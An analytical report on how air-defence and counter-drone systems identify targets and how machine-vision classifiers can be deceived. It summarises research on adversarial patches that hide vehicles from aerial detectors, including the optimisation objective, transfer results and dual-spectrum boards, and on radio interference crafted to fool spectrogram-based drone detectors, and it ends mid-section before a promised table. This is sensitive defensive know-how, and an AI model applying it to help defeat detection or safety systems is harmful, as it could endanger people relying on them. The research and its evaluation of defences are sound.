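# Deceiving machine-vision identification in counter-drone and air-defence systems, and the record of misidentification

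## How an air-defence system decides what is friendly

Air defence detects aircraft, missiles and drones and stops those that threaten troops, ships or cities. Counter-drone systems do the same against small uncrewed aircraft, usually at shorter range, with guns, radio jammers, small missiles or interceptor drones. Before anyone fires, a crew or its equipment must decide whether an object belongs to the enemy, their own side or someone uninvolved in the fighting. In a false alarm, they identify a friendly or harmless object as hostile, which can lead them to shoot down an airliner or commit fratricide, a mistaken attack on their own or allied forces. In a missed threat, they identify a hostile object as friendly or harmless, or fail to notice it.

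For decades, crews have used radio replies, flight plans, radar data and rules written by engineers to decide whether an aircraft is friendly. Some newer counter-drone systems add a learned classifier, a program that sorts inputs, mostly camera images, into categories using rules it derived from labelled examples. Researchers have shown repeatedly that people can deliberately cause such programs to make mistakes. Whether this explains any failures in real operations depends on where the classifier sits in the identification process and what else in that process can fail.

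### From a radar return to an order to fire

Suppose a radar picks up something flying towards an air base at night. At first this is only a detection, meaning that energy came back from a certain direction and distance. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the shared doctrine of the American armed forces, requires a computer process or a human operator to evaluate detections before they become a track, the system's running record of one object's position, speed, height and assigned identity. The Joint Chiefs issued a new edition in April 2023. The U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* lists a change of one verb in the definition of combat identification.

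Small drones already cause problems at this stage. *Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, explains that many air-defence radars are suited to fast, high-flying jets. They detect low, slow, small objects poorly and only at short range, and ground clutter produces false detections.

American doctrine then uses a logic tree, the "ID matrix", to sort tracks into identity categories such as friendly, hostile, neutral and unknown. Units share tracks and labels over data links to form the air picture, the combined display that a crew or command sees. A wrong label can spread over the same links. The Joint Chiefs of Staff caution that units may not all see the same identity information, because their equipment handles data-link messages differently. They advise planners to consider limiting the number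 of identity symbols to reduce confusion.

After a track is labelled, crews still need permission to fire. This comes from the rules of engagement, the orders that state when forces may open fire, and from a weapons status that the air-defence commander sets for an area and a period. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything that nobody has positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", the normal status, they may fire only at tracks identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on orders from a higher command. Crews may therefore fire at an aircraft labelled "unknown" under weapons free, but generally not under the other two. Under any status, every commander keeps the right to respond in self-defence to a hostile act or to demonstrated hostile intent.

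The doctrine also separates the authority to assign an identity, the authority to commit a weapon (for example, to send a fighter towards the object) and the authority to engage. Who holds the authority to engage varies. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations*, when means of identification are scarce, the lowest tactical level with that authority may be the control and reporting centre, a radar and airspace-control facility above the individual battery.

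In the cautious arrangement, a person with that authority orders the shot. Some surface-to-air systems can also detect and engage automatically when many targets arrive at once, and the crew can then at most veto the engagement. The crew has little time to do so. After an order to cease engagement, further firing stops but missiles already in flight continue. "Hold fire" requires the crew to stop those as well, if the equipment allows it. Pettyjohn and Campbell estimate that the whole sequence against a drone, from detection to a decision on a second shot, takes only minutes in most cases.

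Commanders may knowingly accept weaker identification, so some misidentifications result from a policy chosen in advance. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that in a large simultaneous raid, it may be necessary to accept a higher risk of friendly fire so that no attacker gets through.

### The radio challenge and what silence means

The most direct way to identify an aircraft is to have it identify itself, which is called cooperative identification. The main form is identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a friendly aircraft's transponder, a combined receiver and transmitter, answers a radio challenge with a code.

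IFF has several modes, which can run side by side, and the older ones are unencrypted. RF Cafe's *IFF Identification Friend or Foe*, a reprint of handbook text for radio engineers, lists Mode 1 for basic military tracking, Mode 2 for approaches to aircraft carriers, Mode 3, which airliners also use to report to air traffic control, and Mode C, which adds altitude. An unencrypted reply helps sort traffic but is weak proof of identity, because anyone who learns the code can send it. Mode 4 added encryption, so a correct reply showed that the transponder held the current secret key. RTX, which makes IFF equipment, states that the responsible American office stopped generating Mode 4 keys in June 2020 and ordered all systems to convert to the newer Mode 5.

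Mode 5 includes a final check before firing. *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, from the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), describes a "lethal interrogation" that a weapon crew can send to draw a reply even from a transponder on standby. In a joint test off the American east coast in June 2013, most of the equipment worked together, but Patriot, the US Army's surface-to-air missile system, and Aegis, the US Navy's shipborne air-defence system, both needed improvements before their crews could make full use of lethal interrogation. Some command systems also could not pass Mode 5 identities directly over the standard data link. The services were already planning corrections, so these results are not a guide to present equipment, but they show that a sound radio standard can exist for years before the weapons that most need it can use it fully.

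A valid encrypted IFF reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is weak evidence because it has many possible causes. The object may be an enemy, an airliner, which carries no military encryption, or a friendly aircraft whose crew loaded the wrong key. A hill may be blocking the signal, which needs a line of sight, or the battery that sends the challenge may be at fault. All of these cases look the same on the screen, so a missing reply means "unknown" and is not enough to identify an enemy. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) concluded that the jet, which a Patriot missile destroyed in March 2003, had an IFF fault unknown to its crew, most likely a power failure that set off no cockpit warning.

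Identification friend or foe (IFF) systems mostly don't cover small drones. The Joint Chiefs of Staff noted in 2017 that many friendly small drones carry no IFF equipment and are similar or identical to hostile ones.

### Identification without a reply

When the object does not reply, crews turn to non-cooperative identification, which relies on sensor observations of its shape, heat, radio emissions and flight path. Radio receivers can recognise the link between a drone and its pilot by comparing it with a database of known signals, but Pettyjohn and Campbell point out that receivers are useless against a drone that flies a programmed route and transmits nothing. Microphones have a short range and need a library of engine sounds. Cameras are good at showing which model is in the air, but they need an unobstructed view free of fog, rain and cloud. The usual remedy for these limits is to use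 the sensors in sequence, with a microphone or radio receiver raising the alert and a radar or high-resolution camera then examining the object more closely.

Crews can also check an aircraft's track against the corridors, heights, speeds and times that air commanders publish for friendly flights. Doctrine calls this procedural identification. An aircraft that keeps to the plan counts as friendly. If it breaks the rules and nothing else identifies it, crews may assume that it is hostile. The method needs no extra equipment and covers aircraft with dead transponders, but a lost or damaged friendly aircraft may stray from the plan, and an enemy may follow the corridor. It also works only if the plan has reached the battery. A related shortcut is to apply one aircraft's identity to others flying in formation with it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this "guilt by association" and warn that it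 can endanger friends and shelter enemies.

Most small drones lack IFF, so units rely heavily on the plan to identify friendly ones. If a soldier launches a quadcopter without telling the neighbouring unit, that unit has nothing to distinguish it from an enemy drone.

### What a learned detector reports

Most learned classifiers in counter-drone systems are object detectors, which also locate each object in an image. For every object it finds, a detector returns the coordinates of a box, a category from a fixed list, and a score between 0 and 1. For example, it might return a box 40 pixels wide near the top left, the category "quadcopter", and a score of 0.83. Software then discards detections that score below a threshold set by engineers, so this one would go on to the next stage if the threshold were 0.5 but not if it were 0.9. The score can be read as a probability only if someone has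 compared scores with real outcomes, under conditions like those in the field, and corrected them so that detections scored 0.83 are right 83 per cent of the time.

A detector is also limited by its fixed list of categories. If the list contains only "bird", "quadcopter" and "fixed-wing drone", the detector cannot identify a weather balloon. It either gives the balloon a low score in every category or puts it in the nearest one.

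These categories describe appearance, not allegiance. Pettyjohn and Campbell describe the problem as particularly acute in Ukraine, where both armies fly commercially available drones. An engineer might collect 1,000 pictures of one popular quadcopter, 600 from enemy flights and 400 from friendly ones. If the two sets do not differ systematically, the best "hostile" score a classifier can learn from them is about 0.6 for every quadcopter of that model. That score reflects the mix of pictures the engineer happened to collect. The system would label all of these drones hostile at a threshold of 0.5 and none at 0.7. More pictures of the same sort would not help it tell friendly drones from enemy ones.

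An accidental difference between the training images of enemy and friendly drones can be worse than no difference. If the enemy drones appear over snow and the friendly ones over grass, the classifier may score well in testing by sorting the backgrounds. Paint or coloured tape would provide a real difference until the other side copied it, but the camera might not resolve it at a distance. A detector can reasonably distinguish a drone from a bird, identify the model and report whether it appears to carry a load. Deciding whether the drone is hostile requires IFF, the flight plan, the flight path or a person.

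### What makers claim and what outsiders have tested

Pettyjohn and Campbell report that some advanced counter-drone systems use computer vision to combine and compare data from several sensors, which helps them identify targets faster. Most of the public detail comes from the companies that sell the equipment. Defence Industry Europe's *L3Harris and Shield AI showcase AI-enabled drone detection system* describes an American military trial in which L3Harris, a defence manufacturer, ran software from the firm Shield AI on its camera and infrared sensors. According to the article, the combination found hostile drones sooner and farther away than current equipment does, even when buildings or clouds partly hid them. This claim is about detection, so it doesn't show how well the software can tell whose drones they are.

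ClearSky, made by the Israeli company Axon Vision for armoured vehicles, covers more of the chain. Defence Blog's *Israeli firm completes evaluation of AI counter-drone system* reports that it connects a thermal camera to classification software and the vehicle's own weapon, so that everything from detection to interception can run with minimal human delay. The stated reason is that small attack drones arrive faster than a crew can work through the steps by hand. CUAS Hub's *Axon Vision Completes Operational Testing of ClearSky Drone Detection System* reports that trials with further military customers continue, and suggests that the product is therefore still under evaluation and not in full-scale use.

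Armed forces are still buying automation. In July 2026, Soldier Systems (2026) published an announcement by Allen Control Systems that the US Marine Corps had selected its Bullfrog autonomous weapon station for counter-drone defence. The selection is evidence of demand, but it does not measure how often the system identifies correctly.

Independent testing has so far settled little. The police organisation INTERPOL ran a counter-drone exercise in September 2021 and warned that the results are historical and may not predict later performance, a warning that carries more weight five years later. The FAA's *Risk Appetite and RF Threshold Associated with C-UAS in an Airport Environment* (2026) is a notice of work in July 2026 at a Florida test range, where the American aviation regulator and the Transportation Security Administration examined how counter-drone equipment performs in airport conditions.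 The notice gives no scores. Pettyjohn and Campbell complain that military prototype tests often use unrealistic stand-ins for enemy drones and so create false confidence. There appears to be no public, independent accuracy figure for the learned classifier inside a fielded counter-drone system.

### Why a good classifier can be wrong most of the time

Even a reliable accuracy figure would need careful reading. In an invented example, 10 of a day's 1,000 tracks are hostile, and a classifier catches 95 per cent of the hostile tracks and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. It would flag about 20 tracks wrongly and 9 or 10 correctly. The same calculation applies to any detector.

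Of the 10 hostile tracks, the classifier flags 9.5 on average. Of the 990 others, it flags 19.8. The crew sees about 29 "hostile" labels, and about 20 of them are wrong. In general, if *h* is the hostile share of the traffic, *d* the share of hostile tracks that the classifier catches and *f* the share of other tracks that it wrongly flags, then:

share of "hostile" labels that are right = *hd* / (*hd* + (1 − *h*)*f*)

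Here that is 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0198), or 32 per cent. The figure is low because *h* is small. With 99 harmless tracks for every hostile one, the small error rate on harmless tracks produces more hostile labels than the high success rate on hostile ones. With 500 hostile tracks out of 1,000, as in a massed raid, the same classifier would produce 475 correct hostile labels and 10 wrong ones. A crew that learned to trust the classifier during such a raid would trust it too much when few tracks are hostile.

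Moving the threshold changes which error dominates. The table keeps the 1,000 tracks and supposes three settings of one classifier, again with invented rates.

| Threshold | Hostile tracks caught, of 10 | Hostile tracks missed | Other tracks flagged, of 990 | Share of "hostile" labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.9 | 0.1 | 59.4 | 86% |
| Middle | 9.5 | 0.5 | 19.8 | 68% |
| High | 8.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 20% |

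No threshold eliminates both false alarms and missed attackers. At the high threshold, most labels are right, but two in ten attackers get through. The best row depends on what a missed drone would destroy and what happens to a flagged track. Sixty false alarms are a nuisance if a crew member checks another camera, but a catastrophe if a gun fires. Commanders and engineers choose the threshold in advance.

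A second check helps a great deal when its errors are independent of the first's. If another sensor with the same error rates must agree before the system labels a track hostile, false hostile labels fall from about 20 to 0.4, while missed threats rise from 0.5 to about 1. Independence is hard to achieve, because a large bird that resembles a drone to a daylight camera may also resemble one to an infrared camera, and two classifiers trained on the same pictures tend to make the same mistakes.

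### Programmed rules, and two ways to attack a learned model

Patriot and Aegis, the systems behind several of the best-documented misidentifications, were using rules programmed by engineers, not learned vision, when those errors happened. The Ministry of Defence says Patriot identifies hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. A printed pattern cannot fool such rules, and their failures are not evidence of how image classifiers fail.

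Their record is relevant to machine-vision identification because the computer's output is used at the same stage of the decision. A computer labels a track, the crew has very little time, and the crew's training and the surrounding rules determine how much weight the label gets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff name both systems among those that can assign identities automatically. They say the function saves work and time in crowded skies, but warn that it can lead to friendly fire, attacks on civilians or accidental protection of the enemy. A programmed rule with overly broad criteria has the same effect as a classifier threshold that is too low. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it, can also occur with either kind of system. Learned classifiers are harder to check, because an investigator can read a programmed rule and work out which friendly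 aircraft would satisfy it, but can seldom do the same with the rules inside a learned classifier.

An adversary can also attack a learned model in two ways. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the object or scene the camera sees so that a trained model makes a mistake, for instance with an adversarial patch, a printed pattern computed for the purpose. Alhajjar (2022), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an essay for NATO's air-power centre, gives the example of a classifier that mistakes an enemy fighter for a bird. The main constraint is how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows its internals and a black-box attacker does not, though an attack computed on one model sometimes works against another (transfer). Alhajjar recommends training on altered images and keeping people involved, since they can recognise an attack. Human involvement helps only if the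 crew has time to look and can see something other than the classifier's output. The second way is to change the model before the user receives it, by tampering with its training data (data poisoning) or by building in a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen pattern or object (the trigger) is present. The attacker needs access to a supplier, a dataset or a shared model, but the attack can work even if the attacker never learns how the finished system operates.

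## Printed patterns that hide vehicles from aerial detectors

The adversarial patch is the best-studied evasion attack on military-style imagery. An attacker places a patterned sheet on or beside a car or parked aircraft, and an object detector searching drone, tower or satellite images fails to detect the vehicle. In air defence, the equivalent error is a missed threat. Most studies measure how well a pattern hides an object, so they provide no direct evidence about false alarms. They also use cameras that point down at the ground, whereas air-defence cameras point up at small, fast objects, so attacks on drone detectors need separate evidence.

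### How a pattern lowers a detector's score

A detector computes its scores from the pixels of a picture, so anyone who has a copy of it can calculate whether making each pixel slightly darker or redder would raise or lower the score for "car". Engineers use the same kind of calculation to adjust a model during training. The attacker leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only the pixels inside the patch. After many small adjustments, the patch contains a combination of colours that lowers the score.

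A pattern computed for one photograph may fail on the next, because the car has turned or the sun has gone in. The attacker therefore averages over many photographs and over simulated changes in size, angle and light, a method called expectation over transformation. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, use an objective of this kind. With the averaging written out, the attacker looks for the pattern *P* that makes the following sum as small as possible:

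E[ max *s*(*x*, *t*(*P*)) ] + *a* · *N*(*P*) + *b* · *V*(*P*)

- *x* is a photograph from the attacker's collection, and *t* is a random change of size, angle or light, so *t*(*P*) is the patch as a camera might see it.
- *s* stands for the detector's objectness scores, its confidence that each candidate box contains an object. The attacker works on the highest score (max), because a single surviving box is enough to reveal the car.
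- E is the average over photographs and changes.
- *N* is a penalty for colours that a printer cannot reproduce.
- *V*, called total variation, is a penalty for abrupt colour changes between neighbouring points.
- *a* and *b* set how much the two penalties count.

When Woo and Lee left out the last penalty, their patch cut objectness scores by 33 per cent on screen. A moderate penalty raised the cut to about 80 per cent, but a very heavy one lowered it to 47 per cent because the pattern had faded to an almost uniform colour.

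Smoothness matters because a distant camera merges fine detail, so a patch has to work with the coarser pattern that remains. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) describes a decal two metres wide with 256 design points along each side. In the paper's reference picture, each pixel covered 5.6 centimetres of ground, so the decal was only about 36 pixels wide, with roughly seven design points along each side merged into one pixel. At twice the distance with the same lens, it would be 18 pixels wide.

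### From aircraft on a screen to cars in a street

Early aerial work tested patches only in digital images. Den Hollander, Adhikari and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, digitally pasted patches onto pictures of aircraft. One pattern worked on several types of aircraft, and a patch that was small compared with the aircraft could hide all of it from the detector. Random-noise patches of similar size had much less effect, so covering part of the aircraft did not fully explain the result. The team suggested that patches might be more practical than camouflage nets, but left tests of printed patches and other detectors for later work. Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, noted that several other teams had also run only digital tests.

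Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, made one of the first attempts with real objects. They placed printed patches on and near cars and reported that these significantly reduced a detector's performance on overhead images. Patches near a car exploit the detector's use of context, since cars usually appear on roads and in parking bays. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world*, left the target uncovered and patterned only the area around it. They claimed that the effect transferred well between aerial detectors.

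Woo and Lee compared the two placements using YOLOv3, a widely used 2018 model that they had trained further on overhead pictures of cars. The attack was white-box. The test pictures showed a side street from about 40 metres up and a car park from a drone at about 60 metres.

On screen, a patch on the roof cut objectness scores by an average of 73 per cent, and strips around the car cut them by 86 per cent. When printed and tested in the side street, the roof patch worked better, reducing the average score to between 0.20 and 0.34 of its normal value, compared with 0.43 and 0.75 for the strips. Woo and Lee suggest that small placement errors and changes of viewpoint disturb the exact alignment the strips need with the car and its surroundings, while a roof patch moves with the car and stays in view.

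The roof patch was less consistent in the car park, where the three ratios were 0.21, 0.51 and 0.75. A car that normally scores 0.9 would then score about 0.19, 0.46 and 0.67, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would miss it in the first two cases and still report it in the third. Woo and Lee describe printing and filming the patches themselves, but the caption of their results table cites Du and colleagues. The physical figures may therefore be the earlier team's measurements, and it would be unwise to count them as a second confirmation.

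### How much of the effect belongs to the pattern

Any sheet on a car roof covers part of the car, and that alone may cause a detector to miss it. Woo and Lee's on-screen tests measured average precision, a summary of how well a detector finds cars without reporting other things as cars. It was 56 per cent for unpatched pictures, 20 per cent with a random pattern on the roof and 6 per cent with the computed patch in the same place. About 36 of the 50 points lost therefore came from simply having a patch on the roof.

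Shrestha and colleagues focused on comparing each attack with a control, an ordinary decal of the same size. They rendered a synthetic city and tested 2,534 views of three vehicles from heights of 19 to 63 metres. The attacker knew the internals of two models, and the researchers used nine others to test whether the attacks transferred. Four of the eleven models were object detectors, and the rest were segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes.

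With the pattern applied, the four detectors missed between 3 and 7 per cent of the vehicles they had previously found, compared with 1 to 5 per cent with the ordinary decal. The difference never exceeded 2.6 percentage points, and it was at most 1.9 for RetinaNet, the detector whose internals the attacker knew. For the six segmentation models with fixed categories, the differences ranged far more widely, from about 1 to 60 points. A high success rate against one kind of vision model therefore does not reliably predict success against another.

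The results were weak partly because a single decal had to work for every vehicle, height and angle. The team computed a separate printable decal for each of 24 overhead pictures and tested it on that same picture. The segmentation model missed all 24 vehicles, including large areas that the decals did not cover. When one decal was used for all the pictures, it missed 10. A real attacker could not use separate decals, because making them requires the defender's picture before it is taken, but they show that the method itself was capable of much more.

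Limiting the attack to printable colours did not always weaken it. Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and restricted the attack to the colours the printer had produced. This palette was about 46 per cent less vivid than the one usually assumed. It made the decal more effective against three of the six segmentation models but clearly less effective against two of the four detectors.

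The camera's height and angle mattered much more. Against one segmentation model, success in near-vertical views fell from 69 per cent at heights of 19 to 30 metres to 4 per cent at 50 to 63 metres. Across all heights, it fell from 29 per cent within ten degrees of vertical to zero beyond sixty degrees.

The team then printed the decal, put it on two die-cast model cars and photographed them from distances scaled to match the simulated heights. Of 24 pairs of pictures with and without the decal, 21 fell within the simulated range, and the attack failed in all 21. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of 21 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)²¹, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is 0.133, the published upper bound. This is slightly above the simulation's rate of 0.121 for near-vertical views, so the test cannot show that printing weakened the attack.

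Even this bound may be too low. The 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions, and pictures from the same position tend to succeed or fail together. If only the seven positions count as independent trials, the same calculation gives an upper bound of about 0.35. The session's one success came at a distance closer than the simulated range. Shrestha and colleagues also warn against citing their bound for full-size vehicles outdoors. They note that Hartnett and colleagues, who also printed their patches, found the attack substantially harder under such conditions than earlier work had suggested (*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, 2022).

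### What the attacker must know beforehand

To compute the pattern, the attacker needs a model, ideally the defender's own. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the American research institute RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues tested how much each piece of knowledge helps the attacker. They used a simple classifier that labelled small everyday photographs correctly 73 per cent of the time, and attacked it five times, knowing less each time.

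| What the attacker knew | Classifier accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the model's internal values | 8% |
| The training data and the model's design | 10% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| The model's design only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

Secrecy helped the defender surprisingly little. However, these attacks altered whole images digitally, which gives an attacker much more freedom than a printed patch does. Zhang and colleagues warn that results will vary from case to case.

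Patches transfer less reliably between detectors. *CDUPatch* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested patches computed against four detectors of vehicles seen from drones. On screen, each patch hid between 58 and 70 per cent of the vehicles from the detector it was made for, and between 45 and 57 per cent from the other three. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) found larger differences. A patch computed on a publicly trained YOLOv3 reduced the average score for cars from 0.96 to 0.36 on a version that the defender had trained further on local pictures. Against YOLOv11n, a much smaller and newer model, the same kind of patch reduced the score only from 0.66 to 0.55. An attacker who can guess which public model the defender started from therefore has a considerable advantage.

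Neither transfer test was completely blind, because Long and colleagues computed their patches on the same pictures they had used to train the detectors, and Wang and colleagues assumed for simplicity that attacker and defender had the same training pictures. This is realistic when a defender relies on public data. An attacker would not have those pictures if an army trained on its own classified footage, though the RAND test suggests that similar data may be enough. When Zhang and colleagues blurred the pictures available to their least informed attacker, the attack weakened by only two percentage points.

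The sensor and the viewing geometry are harder to guess. The attacker has to design for a specific resolution, range of heights and angles, and part of the spectrum, all of which the defender chooses and can change between flights. This was easy in the side-street tests because the camera was fixed and the attacker had pictures from the same street.

### One board against two kinds of camera

Many drones carry an infrared camera as well as an ordinary one. Long and colleagues, most of whom work at the Chinese Academy of Military Science, tried to fool both cameras with one printed board. They used the fact that dark colours absorb more sunlight and warm more than pale ones, so a coloured pattern also produces a pattern of heat.

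The team photographed printed colour charts with visible-light and infrared cameras and trained a small model to predict how bright each colour would appear in infrared, so they could adjust one set of colours for both kinds of image at once. In tests on drone imagery, the board hid 69 per cent of vehicles from a detector in visible light and 74 per cent in infrared. Without the brightness model, the figures fell to 41 and 21 per cent. Single-colour boards hid at most 11 per cent.

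For the physical tests, Long and colleagues computed patches on a different detector, put them on boards on car roofs, and filmed them from drones. They report that the attack worked at roughly 10 to 100 metres, as long as the angle between board and camera stayed within about 50 to 60 degrees. The evidence is mainly sample pictures and the ranges in which the effect held. They don't give the number of trials behind these results, so the physical success rate is unknown.

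The paper's heat equation multiplies the effect of colour by the strength of the sunlight, so colour has no effect at night, when infrared cameras are most useful. The paper states that the effect persists under cloud.

Agreement between a daylight camera and an infrared one is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, at least by day. Radar is probably a better second check because it does not respond to printed colour, but it can also be deceived. When Zhang and colleagues added simulated metal reflectors to vehicles in radar images, a detector's average precision fell from 57 to 32 per cent. It recovered to 56 per cent after they retrained the detector on images containing the reflectors.

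### RAND's doubts and the newer results

Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects are a smaller risk to the American military than academic papers imply. They based this partly on a field test in which they drove a Jeep with printed patches around a desert property while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet (120 metres). They assumed an attacker with full knowledge of three detectors, and on screen the patches had reduced detection to almost nothing. In the field, the patches disturbed the detectors at low height, but the effect stopped above about 100 feet (30 metres) because the cameras could no longer resolve the patterns.

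The newer studies suggest that 100 feet is not a general limit. The roof patches that Woo and Lee describe lowered scores at 40 and 60 metres, and Long and colleagues report success up to about 100 metres. A patch's effect depends on how many pixels it fills, which depends on the lens and sensor as much as on height. Zhang and colleagues had also placed their Jeep in terrain that two of their three detectors were not designed for, and none of the three had a category for the Jeep.

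The argument about scale still holds for distant surveillance. In RAND's scenario, aircraft watch from 25,000 feet or from 250 kilometres away, and Zhang and colleagues estimated that a patch would then need to be at least the size of a football field. The newer tests all used much shorter distances, closer to those of a small reconnaissance drone hovering over a street or a trench.

RAND's claim that moving vehicles cannot usefully carry patches has held up less well. In the side street, average scores for moving cars with roof patches were 0.29 and 0.34 of normal. Zhang and colleagues had supported the claim by calculating that even a patch with a 99 per cent success rate would fail once every 3.3 seconds of video (one frame in 100 at 30 frames a second), often enough for software to follow the vehicle. This calculation is too favourable to the defender, because successive frames show the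 car from nearly the same angle and in the same light, so failures would tend to come in clusters with longer gaps between them.

Results conflict on how much effectiveness a pattern loses when it is printed. Shrestha and colleagues recorded no success within their intended range, while Wang and colleagues found that a printed patch worked about as well as the digital one. On the publicly trained YOLOv3, the printed patch reduced the average score for cars from 0.83 to 0.01. Wang and colleagues used a fixed camera on a street familiar to the attacker, who trained on pictures from that setup. Shrestha and colleagues required one decal to work from many angles and heights, limited it to a plausible design, and used different models. Nobody has yet varied these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most, though the attacker's familiarity with the site seems a likely candidate.

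RAND's other objection was that cheaper and simpler ways of hiding often work better. The newer studies don't address this, because none of them compared a patch with a camouflage net or a tarpaulin. Nets and tarpaulins also hide a vehicle from people, whereas a bright pattern on a car roof may fool the software but attract the attention of anyone who looks at the same picture.

### Defences and their cost in ordinary accuracy

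One approach is to train the detector to be less affected by patches. The standard version, adversarial training, includes pictures altered to deceive the model in its training data. Wang and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that this can reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures by up to 20 per cent, and that one method for object detectors reduced average precision by 36 per cent. Adversarial training also needs a lot of labelled data, and a defender at a new site may have only a few hundred pictures.

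Their own method, ARMOR, is designed for that shortage. The defender first trains the detector on local pictures in the usual way. In the second stage, everything outside the marked cars is blacked out so that the detector learns from the cars instead of the background, and each car carries a patch of random colours so that the detector learns to tolerate patches. The third stage mixes the original pictures back in. Without this stage, the detector tended to report anything that was not black, and its average precision on ordinary pictures fell to 0.64, compared with 1.00 when the stage was included. That drop is a warning to air-defence crews that a defence against missed threats can produce false alarms.

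Wang and colleagues tested ARMOR with YOLOv3 on the side-street pictures, using 780 for training and 63 for testing. The table shows the average score for cars. A car is usually reported only if its score reaches 0.5.

| Detector | No patch | Patch computed on the public model, on screen | The same kind of patch, printed | Patch computed against the detector itself, on screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
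| Publicly trained model | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Ordinary local training | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

The defence lowers the average score on ordinary pictures by only 0.04 compared with ordinary local training, and its average gain against attacks is large. When the attacker knew the defence, however, individual scores varied widely around the average of 0.62, so the detector probably still missed a sizeable minority of cars. The most effective of the other versions of the attack that the team tried lowered the average to 0.48, just under the threshold.

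ARMOR lost more performance on vehicles without patches when conditions changed. To test motion blur, Wang and colleagues filmed palm-sized model cars driven by pull-back motors. Without a patch, ARMOR's average score was 0.65, compared with 0.95 for ordinary local training. With a printed patch, ARMOR scored 0.59 and the ordinary model 0.23. A defender who mostly meets fast vehicles without patches would lose a good deal of everyday performance in exchange for protection against patches.

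Other defences alter the picture before it reaches the detector. Some search for a patch and mask it, and others compress the picture to destroy fine patterns. A third method averages the detector's output over many noisy copies of the picture. In the same tests, average scores against the transferred patch were 0.31 to 0.48 with these three methods. Printable patches are smooth by design, so compression barely damages them, and a program that searches for unusual detail may not find them. In one example, the patch-finder masked the right area but the detector still missed the car.

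The RAND team tried more drastic defences on their photograph classifier. Shuffling the pixels of each picture in a secret way made attacks much less effective but reduced ordinary accuracy by 20 per cent. They also considered splitting the training data between several models and keeping all but one in reserve, in case an enemy stole the one in use. Models trained on a third of the data each were weaker, and under a black-box attack they were right only 10 to 12 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for a single model trained on all the data.

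They mainly recommended running several detectors on the same scene, each trained for a different apparent target size, and sending the picture to a person when the detectors disagree. A patch that works at one scale is unlikely to work at all of them. The approach requires more computing and more reviewers, but it does not weaken the individual models. Woo and Lee suggest a related check for video, in which software looks for a vehicle whose score changes unusually from frame to frame.

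Zhang and colleagues say that a defender who finds a patch can also retrain the detector on pictures of it, often trivially, and estimate that a software update could go out within hours. Noticing the attack may take much longer because a well-hidden vehicle produces no alert. Discovery then depends on luck, statistical warnings or how often people check pictures in which the software found nothing.

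## Attacks on drone detectors and on drones that follow by camera

Most patch studies concern vehicles on the ground, photographed from above. Two recent experiments concern drones. In the first, a drone's operator hides it from a radio receiver that searches for drones. In the second, a person being followed by a drone opens a patterned umbrella, which makes the drone misjudge the distance and come too close. Far fewer researchers have tried patterning a drone to escape a camera, which is the attack that matters most to a camera-based counter-drone system.

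### Why a vision attack works on a radio receiver

Some newer drone detectors turn the short radio bursts exchanged by a drone and its controller into images. Software cuts the received signal into brief slices and calculates the strength of each frequency in each slice. It places the slices side by side to form a spectrogram, an image with time on one axis, frequency on the other, and brightness showing strength. A burst appears as a bright block, and different drone models produce different arrangements of blocks. Engineers can train an ordinary object detector on these images to draw a box marking a signal's time and frequencies and label it with the drone model. The method can separate several transmitters at once and does not need a clear view of the drone.

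A detector that classifies spectrograms is vulnerable to the same kind of computed pixel changes as one that detects cars in images. But an attacker cannot put a physical patch on a spectrogram, and a change computed pixel by pixel may not correspond to any signal that a transmitter can send.

In *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (2025), Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel calculated backwards from the detector's score, through the image, to the radio signal, and adjusted the signal itself. A separate transmitter then sends weak interference alongside the drone's normal traffic. The team computed this interference to lower the score for one chosen drone model and leave the scores for other models unchanged. Leaving the other scores unchanged makes the attack harder to notice, because a crew would suspect jamming if their receiver suddenly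 lost every drone.

### How far radio detection fell

The team recorded four drone models (the Mavic 2 Zoom, Mavic Pro, Mavic Air and Matrice 600) in a shielded room and trained five detectors on the spectrograms. The detectors were four versions of YOLO (v5, v8, v9 and v11) and Faster R-CNN, an older design. The team used one part of the recordings for the detectors under attack and another for the attacker's practice copies. Both parts came from the same collection, so even the least informed attacker had realistic data on the right drones.

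The table shows average precision for the Mavic 2 Zoom when the team added the interference digitally. Each range covers the five detectors.

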